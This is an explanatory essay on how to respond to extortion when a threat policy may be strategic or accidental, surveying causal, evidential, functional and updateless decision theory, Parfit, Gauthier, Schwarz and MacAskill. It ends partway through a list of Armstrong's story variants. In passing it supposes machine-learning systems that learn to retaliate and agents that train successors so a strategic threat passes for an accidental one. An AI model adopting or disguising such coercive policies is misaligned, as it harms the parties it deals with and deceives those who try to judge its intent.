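# How to respond to extortion policies that may be strategic or accidental

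## What is the problem?

Extortion is demanding something from someone and threatening to harm them if they refuse. Game theorists and philosophers have written about it since the 1950s, mostly assuming that the extortionist chose to make the threat and expected to profit from it. This assumption matters because someone who threatens for profit has no reason to threaten a victim who will not give in. But some threats arise in other ways. An animal may have evolved to attack any rival that withholds food, and a machine-learning system may learn to retaliate during training without any engineer intending it. It is unclear whether victims should respond to such threats as they would to ordinary extortion, and even less clear what they should do when they cannot tell which kind of threat they face.

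Suppose one agent, the target, can read the complete decision procedure of another, the threatener, but can't see how it came about. The target finds a rule to leave the other party alone if it pays and punish it if it does not. The rule may be strategic, added by a designer who estimated that most of the agents the threatener was likely to meet would pay. Or it may be accidental. A developer may have trained the system to guard a warehouse and rewarded it for striking at anyone who took goods, and a garbled form of that habit survived when the owner used the system in negotiations. In that case, nobody considered how targets would respond. The code is identical either way, so the target can't tell from it why the rule is there.

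The designer's rule has a strategic origin because someone adopted it expecting targets to pay. The guard's rule arose through training, evolution or error, and no one adopted it for its effect on targets, so its origin is accidental.

### A worked example

A few numbers make the conflict exact.

| What happens | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | −4 | +4 |
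| Threat, target refuses, threatener punishes | −10 | −1 |

The demand, *d*, is 4; the harm to a target that refuses, *h*, is 10; and the cost to the threatener of punishing, *c*, is 1. Payment transfers 4 units from the target to the threatener, while punishment destroys 11. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a similar example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Her demand is a tenth of the harm, compared with two fifths in the table, but in both cases the victim loses less by paying than by being punished.

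Suppose the target knows that the threat is real and that the threatener will carry it out. Paying leaves the target with −4 and refusing leaves it with −10, so paying saves 6. How the threatener came to have its rule does not affect this difference.

Before making a threat, a threatener that will certainly punish refusal and thinks the target will pay with probability *p* can expect to gain 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1. This is positive only if *p* is above one fifth. Against a target that never pays, the threatener expects −1 from threatening and 0 from staying away, so it stays away if it does this calculation, and the target ends up with 0. A target that always pays can expect to be threatened and lose 4. Refusing is therefore 6 units worse than paying once the threat has been made, but a policy of refusing is 4 units better beforehand, provided that the threatener does this calculation.

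### Acts, policies and commitments

An act is something an agent does on one occasion, such as handing over 4 units today. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it might meet, such as refusing every demand backed by a threat. Ex ante means before the threat is known, and ex post means after it has arrived. In the example, paying is the better act ex post, but refusing may be the better policy ex ante.

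*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the decision theories popular on the internet forum LessWrong, uses a simple case of blackmail to show where the disagreement lies. A near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100, and it would not have made the threat if it had predicted a refusal. Everyone agrees that the victim should bind itself in advance to refuse, if it can. The disagreement is over what a victim that is not bound should do once it has received the demand.

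In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people on a desert island. One owns a bomb, always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The worker frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and does it so visibly that the master cannot doubt it. Then the master briefly forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless the worker gives him a coconut. The worker refuses, as he is now disposed to, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the worker to acquire the disposition but irrational for him to refuse. The story is awkward for a policy of refusal because the master makes the last threat after a lapse of memory, not a calculation that the worker will give in, and a disposition he has forgotten cannot deter him.

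An agent makes a commitment when it removes its own later options, or makes them less attractive, so that others can count on what it will do. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to believe the threatener will carry it out. An ordinary threatener has trouble being credible because, once the target has refused, punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and gains it nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the study of bargaining. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes threateners who stake their reputation on following through, sign contracts with third parties, or hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. A threatener might also feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh that loss, though Schelling remarks that this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful.

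In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) gives a similar list of ways a blackmailer can make his threats believable: he can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he forfeits if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that some blackmailers, like Hitler, do not need to pretend to be irrational. So from early on, the theory has included threateners who never made a sensible calculation and whose threats are believable without any deliberate effort.

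When the target can read the procedure, it knows the threat is credible, because it sees the instruction to punish and nothing that would override it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, thinks powerful AIs might come close to this, for instance by deploying subagents whose binding instructions others can audit.

Targets can also commit to refusing. Schelling observes that someone too obstinate to heed a threat may deter it, and that real obstinacy may be more convincing than pretended obstinacy. But he adds that if the threatener is not persuaded and commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Baumann finds no obvious answer to who gives way even when two agents can simulate each other exactly. The threatener may foresee a refusal and back down, but it is just as plausible that the target foresees the punishment and gives in.

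### Threats and warnings

People use the word "threat" too broadly in ordinary speech. For Schelling, someone makes a threat when he declares that, if some contingency arises, he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do at that point. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police has every incentive to call them, so Schelling suggests calling this a "warning". Telling the trespasser that he will be shot is a threat. For Parfit, a warning announces something that would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, while a threat announces something that would be worse for both.

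A threat is a conditional commitment to harm the target if it refuses a demand, even though carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. A warning is a statement that one will do something harmful to the target that is in one's own interest anyway. The rule in the worked example is a threat because the threatener loses 1 by punishing (*c* = 1). If it gained 1 instead, the same words would be a warning, and a reputation for refusing would do nothing to stop the punishment. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post about bargaining, gives the example of a bank that will repossess the house of a borrower in arrears. The bank is protecting its money, so a borrower who ignores it on the principle of never yielding to threats will lose the house. Writers disagree about where the boundary between threats and warnings lies, especially for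 agents that have changed their own incentives, but the worked example is clearly a threat.

### What the decision theories compare

Theories of rational choice differ on whether to judge the act or the policy. In the four that matter here, the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. But the theories differ on which probabilities the agent should use.

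An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) compares its available acts by what each would bring about. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) compares them by how good the news would be that it had performed each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for both. An FDT agent compares the possible outputs of its own decision procedure, and counts what follows from each output wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent compares whole policies using the beliefs it held before it observed anything, then does what the best policy prescribes.

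Two old puzzles show how CDT and EDT differ. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is already inside. An EDT agent takes only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. In the other puzzle, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. The CDT agent smokes, while the EDT agent gives up smoking, which does it no good.

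An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares justify both choices by what the outcome depends on. The predictor has modeled the agent, so her forecast depends on how the agent decides, but the lesion models no one, and whether cancer develops doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT can reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking both remains the rational act. Parfit draws the same distinction between disposition and act in the case of threats.

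FDT and UDT are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies. An example in *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference article on the subject, shows why that can matter. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent that works out its answers to heads and tails separately can end up with $10, while one that chooses them together always gets $20.

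These theories give sharply conflicting advice about blackmail. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's recommendation "insane".

### Why the origin of the rule seems to matter

The two histories of the rule differ in the same way as the predictor and the lesion. The designer worked like the predictor: it modeled how targets decide, and would have left the rule out if its model had been different. The warehouse guard is more like the lesion, or like a rock, the usual image in discussions of these problems. A driver swerves for a boulder because it will keep rolling whatever the driver's policy is. A policy of refusing yields 0 against a chooser that foresees refusal but −10 against a rock, while a policy of paying yields −4 against either. Knowing the history would therefore seem to be worth up to 6 units to a target.

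But a policy's history is only a clue to what makes that difference. A threat is responsive if the threatener would not have made it to a target known to refuse, and unresponsive if it would have made it regardless. A strategic origin suggests that a threat is responsive but doesn't guarantee it. If the designer could not tell targets apart and half of them pay, the rule earns an average of 1.5 per encounter, and the half who refuse are threatened too. A threat can also be responsive without anyone having planned it. For example, evolution could produce an animal that bullies only rivals that look likely to yield.

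A worse complication is that choosers can imitate rocks. If targets pay rocks and refuse choosers, every chooser that passes for a rock collects 4 from each target it meets. A chooser might erase the record of its calculations, or train a successor until the habit appears and then point to the training. Another commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a low-tech version, sending a representative who has no power to discuss terms, as companies do with customer-service staff.

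The post recommends responding to a stone with "Threat" written on it just as one would to any other threatener, because people who ignore a threatener's internals get fewer stones thrown at them. One reader objected that drivers do swerve for boulders, so agents stand to gain by making themselves look like part of nature. A reply in the thread was that a boulder somebody made to influence others is still a threat, and that only natural boulders deserve a swerve. This rule requires knowing the boulder's history, so it doesn't help a target looking at code that would be identical whether it arose by design or by accident.

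The Center on Long-Term Risk speculates that advanced AIs could make their commitments depend on another agent's commitment and on the beliefs and decision theory that produced it. A target that can't see what produced a commitment has to respond to the designer's rule and the guard's rule in the same way. It gives 4 units to every impostor if it pays, but loses 10 each time the rock is real if it refuses.

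## Why refuse a demand that is cheaper to meet?

In the worked example, a target that has already received a threat loses 6 units more by refusing than by paying. Some decision theorists think it should still refuse, even if it never committed to refusing. Their usual example is mechanical blackmail, from the paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares introduce functional decision theory.

### The mechanical blackmail problem

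A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter. Should a victim who receives the letter pay?

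The demand here is a thousandth of the harm, and punishing costs the blackmailer as much as it costs the victim. If she had to guess whether the victim would pay, and put the chance at *p*, she would expect to gain 1,000*p* − 1,000,000(1 − *p*) dollars. Running the program would be worth it only if she were more than 99.9% sure of payment, whereas the threatener in the worked example only had to be more than 20% sure. Her decision therefore depends almost entirely on her forecast of whether the victim will pay.

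Yudkowsky and Soares give the problem to three imaginary agents: Carl, who follows CDT, Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. Carl reasons that the program is already running and he can't change that. He can lose $1,000 or $1,000,000, so he pays, and Eve pays for much the same reason. The blackmailer sent them letters because she can follow this reasoning too. Carl and Eve would both have paid to bind themselves to refuse before she made her prediction.

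Fiona considers what would happen if her decision procedure, given a letter, produced the output "pay" or the output "refuse". If the output were "pay", the blackmailer, who has an accurate model of the procedure, would predict payment and run the program, and Fiona would lose $1,000. If it were "refuse", the blackmailer would predict a refusal and not run the program, so no letter would come and Fiona would lose nothing.

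| What the agent imagines | Chance that a letter comes | Loss if it comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl pays | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Carl refuses | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fiona pays | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fiona refuses | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Carl and Fiona disagree only about how likely they would be to get a letter if they refused. Fiona refuses, and since the blackmailer foresees this, she never gets a letter. She would still refuse if the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes, as long as they were rare enough.

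Fiona imagines that no letter came while she is holding one, which is odd, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring evidence. She uses the letter to identify which output of her procedure she is now deciding, the one for victims with letters or the one for people without. She still considers worlds in which it was never sent, because what she observes may depend on what she would do. They add that Carl's reasoning also contains an impossibility, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines that a perfect predictor was wrong about him.

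A defender of CDT can answer that, once the letter has arrived, paying is better whatever the blackmailer predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same argument in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one if the contents stay fixed. They think the argument begs the question, because holding the prediction fixed while varying the act assumes that the two are independent, which is what CDT and FDT disagree about.

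### Choosing policies instead of acts

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) bases its argument for refusing on policies. In its counterfactual blackmail problem, an AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher has the system's source code, can predict it perfectly, and has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and only a $100 million payment from the system will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

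The demand is now two thirds of the harm, so paying is much less of a bargain, but a CDT system still pays because $100 million is less than $150 million. But when people are asked what kind of system they would build, they compare "always pay" with "never pay" and choose "never pay". A CDT agent would also build a system that never pays, even though the agent itself pays when it faces the demand.

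Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose among policies, as UDT does. An agent that chooses policies loses nothing, since one policy it can choose is to respond to each observation in whatever way looks best at the time. An agent that picks each act only after an observation can't always copy the policy-chooser. In the blackmail case, the policy-chooser acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. The argument relies on average results judged in advance, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the results should be judged after the virus is out.

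Choosing policies isn't always enough. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher has the system's original source code, and the system can modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Installing a patch that makes it refuse would deter him, but a CDT system doesn't see this because it regards the researcher's copy of its old code as causally separate from itself. It reasons that if the copy would have installed the patch, the researcher will stay away whatever the system does, and if not, he will release the virus and the system will be better off able to pay. A CDT system that is sure of the second possibility would give up $49 million to avoid being patched, since paying the researcher costs it $50 million less than refusing. A version of CDT that chooses policies makes the same mistake. To see that the patch works, the system has to treat its own choice and the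 copy's choice as one output, as Fiona does with her own choice and that of the blackmailer's model of her.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a demand that CDT agents refuse and EDT agents meet. The trading system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if the scandal is false and the system will pay, or if it is true and the system will refuse. The EDT system pays because, once it has received the message, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal. It loses $100.2 million on average, while a system that refuses loses $0.6 million, the expected cost of the scandal. The message is blackmail in name only, because the researcher can neither cause nor prevent the scandal.

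### Parfit's threat-ignorers

Parfit arrived at a policy of refusal in 1984 without proposing a new theory of choice. He imagines people who are transparent (they can't deceive one another) and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller and letting everyone know. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when doing so hurts him, but he only makes threats he expects to profit from. The others would have to believe him, so he could take the largest share of whatever they produced together, or enslave them.

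Parfit's answer to threat-fulfillers is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to a threat, even if he expects to suffer for refusing. Threat-fulfillers who can see this will leave him alone, because they would otherwise have to carry out their threats and be worse off themselves.

This is how the worker on the desert island wins his freedom. He can't kill his master, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. Parfit approves of acquiring the disposition because the risk that the master will make another threat afterwards is small, and slavery is wretched enough to make that risk worth taking. But he condemns the later refusal over the coconut as "disastrous for me and better for no one", and describes someone in this position as "rationally irrational".

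Parfit thinks an act can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the disposition that leads to it. To assume otherwise, he thinks, is to confuse the usefulness of a belief with its truth. Suppose the correct theory of rationality is that people should do what is best for themselves. Under this theory, the worker may have reason to make himself believe that it's rational to ignore threats even when doing so is worse for him, but that belief is false. If the theory is wrong, its implications about what to believe don't support the claim that ignoring the threats is rational. In another of Parfit's cases, a man makes himself irrational for a while to protect himself from an armed robber. He would be foolish to recover his reason while the robber is still in the house, but what he does in the meantime is still irrational.

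Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation. An FDT agent doesn't need to change its disposition or hold a useful false belief, because it always does what it would have bound itself to do. The two views lead to different results only when deterrence has failed and the agent faces a real threat. Even then, Fiona's reasoning wouldn't automatically support refusing the coconut, because the master had forgotten the disposition that was supposed to deter him. She would have to ask how often the master forgets, and how many threats a policy of refusal prevents the rest of the time.

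### Gauthier's two answers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to reconcile the rationality of having a disposition with the rationality of acting on it, and changed his mind about threats while doing so. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, reconstructs both of his positions and argues against each. The main example is nuclear deterrence, where a leader wants as few people as possible to be harmed. Her enemy can see her character, so she can't bluff, and her only hope of preventing an attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate. But if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating will only add to the deaths.

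In 1984 Gauthier held that an intention is rational if forming it has the best expected results, and that acting on it is rational if forming it was rational. On this view, the leader should intend to retaliate, and should do so if deterrence fails. Likewise, in the worked example, intending to refuse gives the target 0 and intending to pay gives −4, so refusing would be rational even when it leads to −10.

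By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that nobody could rationally carry out such an intention. His new test compares acting on an intention with never having formed it. For example, a driver will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 in town. Once in town, the traveller would be richer if he didn't pay, but paying still leaves him far better off than if he had never intended to, because he would have died in the desert. Gauthier calls this kind of intention an assurance, and his new test allows it. The test rules out the leader's intention to retaliate, because acting on that intention leaves her worse off than if she had never formed it.

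Gauthier calls an intention that fails the test a "threat", and by his definition a target's intention to refuse is also a threat. If the threatener punishes the target for refusing, the target ends up with −10, whereas without the intention it would have paid and ended up with −4. The threatener's intention to punish also fails the test, because carrying it out leaves the threatener with −1 instead of 0. Two agents who both followed the later theory would never threaten each other, but a target that follows it has no defense against a threatener that doesn't.

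The later theory also rules out some useful promises. Suppose someone offers to make it 80% likely that he will cooperate first if you guarantee that you will cooperate second. This may be a very good deal, but you might have to cooperate after he has failed to, which would leave you worse off than if you had never agreed. Gauthier accepted that his theory forbids deals like this.

MacIntosh thinks neither theory gets people to do what they intended. Once the enemy has decided whether to attack, the leader's intention can have no further effect. If her preferences haven't changed, it is now best for her to intend not to retaliate, so she should switch to that intention. The enemy can foresee this. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and it arises for assurances as well as threats.

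He also thinks the 1994 theory contradicts itself. The leader could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. Under the theory, she should do this because it would probably prevent an attack, but she also shouldn't, because it would give her an intention the theory forbids.

MacIntosh proposes that it can be rational to change what one wants. The leader should come to want revenge on anyone who attacks after her warning, so that retaliating will serve the desires she has by then. A target could likewise learn to hate giving in more than it hates the punishment. This solves the reversion problem because there is no longer an old aim to revert to. But the punishment is still just as bad by the target's original standards, so someone who sides with Parfit about the coconut may feel that MacIntosh has only moved the irrationality earlier.

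### Objections to functional decision theory

When Schwarz called FDT's advice insane, he was thinking of a case from *On Functional Decision Theory* in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter future blackmailers. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since the victim can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. He admits that neither side can prove its case here from neutral premises.

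Schwarz then considers the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents who have already received a demand, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better overall only if one also counts the demands they never received. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count these, but the engineer would also have to consider the agent's environment. If someone were out to punish FDT agents, building one would be a mistake.

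Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a world unfair. They make their claim only for fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on what it does in the situation at hand, whatever theory it used to decide. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona would. The game looks unfair to Fiona, even though its rule refers only to actions. Schwarz suspects that any definition on which FDT always wins would have to be tailored to FDT. A defender of CDT could say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent no longer controls.

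Schwarz also thinks Fiona's reasoning leads to absurd results when the past event isn't a blackmailer's prediction. In his example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent in his place.

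Schwarz's more technical worry is that Fiona has to imagine something impossible. Her decision procedure is a mathematical function, so it has only one output for a given input. To suppose that it had another is to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and by ordinary logic everything follows from that, including both that the letter comes and that it doesn't. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and Soares and Fallenstein had already acknowledged that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

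Schwarz's alternative resembles MacIntosh's. He would build a CDT agent with different desires, for instance one so proud that it would rather ruin itself and the blackmailer than submit. A blackmailer who knew this would leave the agent alone, and refusing would have the best consequences judged by the agent's own desires.

The best-known counterexample to FDT is in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). Someone must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but visibly contains a live bomb. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because he predicted that this person would take the right-hand box. Had he predicted the opposite, he would have left the left-hand box empty. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death. This policy saves $100 almost every time, so before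 the prediction is made, it is the better one unless the agent values its life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. But once the agent sees the bomb, following the policy means dying to save $100. MacAskill considers it a serious fault that FDT can recommend an option that is certain to turn out worse than another.

The structure is the same as in blackmail, with the $100 as the demand and the bomb as the punishment. FDT's defenders reply that the example is persuasive because it focuses on a case that almost never happens. They compare the person with the bomb to a gambler who took an excellent bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the critics misunderstand the predictor. It argues that an agent and an accurate predictor of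 it compute the same function, like a person and a calculator working out 34 + 42, so it makes no sense to imagine changing one answer without changing the other.

A reader commenting on Schwarz's post quoted another defense of refusing, from a LessWrong user. The user argued that the person considering the blackmail might be real or might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that the decision to pay or refuse determines which. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he decides could make him hypothetical. The defense at least has a clear meaning if the predictor is infallible, because an agent that refuses could then face the demand only in a prediction. If the predictor can be wrong, some agents who refuse are real and suffer the harm.

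Another objection is that FDT agents are deluded, because they act as if they could control the past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are no better off if the world is deterministic, since a CDT agent can then take only one action but still chooses by imagining that it takes others. They see no reason to call it a delusion to imagine a different output of one's decision procedure if it is acceptable to imagine a different act. This seems a fair reply, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's question about impossible suppositions.

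Both sides agree that FDT agents do better on average across everything that might have happened, and that CDT agents do better in the situation where the letter has already arrived. In the comments under his post, Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is how an agent handles the problems it faces, however it came to face them.

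### Commitment instead of choice

Everyone agrees that it's good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests extending this to every case through a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it acts just as an FDT agent would, without having to believe that refusing is rational once the demand has arrived. As a compromise, decision theory could go on studying which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" studied how agents should bind their future selves to irrational ones.

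This is close to Parfit's view, but the psychology differs. Parfit's worker had to make himself believe that ignoring threats is rational. The commitment theorist doesn't believe this and refuses out of loyalty to an earlier self. The essay retells the bomb story with a terrified man who reaches for the safe box but can't betray the person he used to be. The author says that whether anyone could actually do this is an empirical question, but thinks the mechanism is fairly ordinary, as when people tell themselves at night to get up early and then do so in the morning.

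The essay doesn't settle which commitments would have been good to make, and that is most of the difficulty. One reader asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever he had to split $10 with someone. If both people made that commitment, they could never agree on a split. A commitment also comes too late for an agent whose earlier self an opponent has already studied, as in retro blackmail. The author thinks people needn't worry about this because nobody has predicted them in enough detail, but that reassurance doesn't extend to the trading system, whose original code the researcher has copied.

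The author doesn't fully believe in the truce either, and writes in a footnote that the framing ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions about what depends on a decision. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the truce concedes too much. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which agents should always do what is rational than accept that they should force their future selves to be irrational. The proposal changes very little for a target deciding whether to pay, since its advice is the same as FDT's.

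### What every argument for refusing assumes

In all these arguments, whether the threat gets made depends on what the target is disposed to do. Fiona's blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts payment, and the researcher releases the virus only if he is sure of payment. Parfit's threat-fulfiller leaves a threat-ignorer alone because he can see that the target ignores threats. Gauthier's leader forms her intention because the enemy will see it and be less likely to attack. The blackmailer in the commitment essay wouldn't have attempted blackmail if he had foreseen a refusal. Schwarz's proud agent and MacIntosh's vengeful one need an opponent who notices their pride or vengefulness and cares about the consequences.

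Now suppose that a fault, rather than a person, starts the program in the mechanical blackmail problem on the first of every month, and the program writes to whoever is next on a list. Carl's calculation stays the same, but Fiona's changes. When she imagines refusing, the letter still comes, because sending it didn't depend on her decision procedure. She now expects to lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so she pays, as Carl does. FDT therefore has no general rule against giving in to threats. It recommends refusing when refusal would have prevented the threat or made it sufficiently less likely.

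Fiona can do these calculations because the problem specifies what the letter depends on. A real target would have to find that out, and Yudkowsky and Soares name this as the main open question for their theory. Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for discovering which events depend on the output of a decision procedure.

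## What separates a threat from a warning, a trade or a falling boulder?

Fiona refuses to pay a blackmailer who predicts her choice, but she pays a faulty program that writes to whoever is next on a list. She can treat them differently because the problems specify why the letters were sent. Most targets have to classify a demand themselves, and people have proposed several tests for doing so. The tests give the same result in the worked example but conflicting results in other cases.

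Four such cases will be useful here. A bank tells a borrower in arrears that it will repossess his house unless he pays. A manufacturer tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5% within a month or lose the contract. Bandits tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die, though the bandits would also profit from killing them and taking all of it. The last case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The second player announces that she will reject any offer below half.

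### Does punishing cost the threatener anything?

For Parfit, as in game theory textbooks, a threatener is someone who would be worse off for carrying out the harm. The bank gets its money back by selling the house and the bandits get the wheat, so both are giving warnings. The player in the ultimatum game is making a threat, because rejecting $4 costs her $4 and the proposer $6. The manufacturer is giving the supplier a useful warning if it has found another seller whose prices are 5% lower, but it is making a threat if it has no other seller and hopes it won't have to follow through.

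Small details can determine whether a burglar is making a threat or giving a warning. She may prefer not to shoot a householder who resists, because the neighbors would hear and the police would put more effort into a murder than a theft. If nobody is near and the householder could identify her, she may prefer to shoot. But then he needs a reason to believe she won't shoot him after he pays. Schelling observes that many threats are useless without a promise. Threatening spies with relentless pursuit won't make them give themselves up unless they can also expect immunity. He thinks it is probably best to treat threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, in which someone commits himself to respond differently to different choices.

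A more serious weakness of this test is that threateners can change how much punishing hurts them. One of Schelling's examples of commitment is giving the authority to punish to sadists. Because sadists enjoy punishing, a demand that was a threat from their employer becomes a warning from them. The player in the ultimatum game could say that she has already altered her own mind so that accepting less than half would hurt her more than the money is worth. She would then claim to be reporting a fact about herself, but someone else could say the same about accepting less than nine tenths.

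The philosopher Robert Nozick looked at the threatener's reasons instead. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on his 1969 essay of that name, explains his view with an employer who says he will close his plant if the workers elect a union. If he would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to deter them, he is making a threat. If he would rather close and is only letting them know, he is giving a warning. An employer with no preference loses nothing by closing, so he is giving a warning by Parfit's definition, but Nozick would call it a threat if he commits to closing in order to deter the workers.

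The hardest case is the employer who really would prefer to close, but announces this in the hope of influencing the vote. The handout compares him to a teacher who warns a lazy student that he will fail. The teacher wants to change the student's behavior, but she would fail him for bad work anyway, so Nozick doesn't count her warning as a threat. Critics could reply that the distinction is unstable if the announcement's only purpose is to influence people.

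Reasons are also hard to identify in a machine. When LessWrong users discussed whether a threat is an attempt to harm someone on purpose, one objected that source code "just does stuff". Another suggested that an agent harms someone on purpose if it acts only because the victim minds. Builders who demolish a planet because it lies on the fastest route for an interstellar highway aren't threatening its inhabitants. They would be threatening them if they would have taken another route had the inhabitants not minded. This definition can be applied to code, but the user who proposed it couldn't say whether rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game would be a threat under it.

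### Worse than what?

Another approach is to ask what the demand does to the target. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, described blackmail as a situation in which someone else's decision leaves the target with two options, both worse than the default. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for the target than what is on offer. By this definition, the bandits are extortionists regardless of what they would gain by killing, because the farmers were better off before the bandits came. The player who rejects low offers is not an extortionist, because her rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, which is what he had before the game.

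Nesov was suspicious of this definition because it relies on a default that can no longer happen once the target is deciding how to respond. But without a default, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, so not blowing up your car would count as giving you a present. Nesov guessed that people simply call a demand "blackmail" once their minds have decided, by processes they don't understand, that it is better not to cooperate. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail leaves people to judge mostly by intuition which demands to refuse.

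Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, wrote a comic story that shows how hard it is to fix the default. A Baron has love letters that would embarrass both him and a Countess, and he orders an acolyte to publish them unless she gives him a valuable vase. This is plainly blackmail. Publication would hurt the Baron too, so the order makes sense only as a way to get the vase. (It goes wrong because a servant has already broken the vase, and the acolyte publishes the letters as instructed.)

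Then the Countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop that the Countess also knows, and he hurries off to buy it and sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for the sandal himself, and she would rather he stayed out of it, so this looks like the affair of the letters. Armstrong keeps changing the facts:

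- The Baron already owns everything in the shop but has ordered his staff to give it all to charity, and he cancels the gift.
- The sandal has been destroyed, so he pays a god to make another, which leaves the god too busy to make one for the Countess.
- Having spent 19.98 silver pieces, he commits himself to accepting no less than 20.
- He considers giving her the sandal as a present and decides against it.

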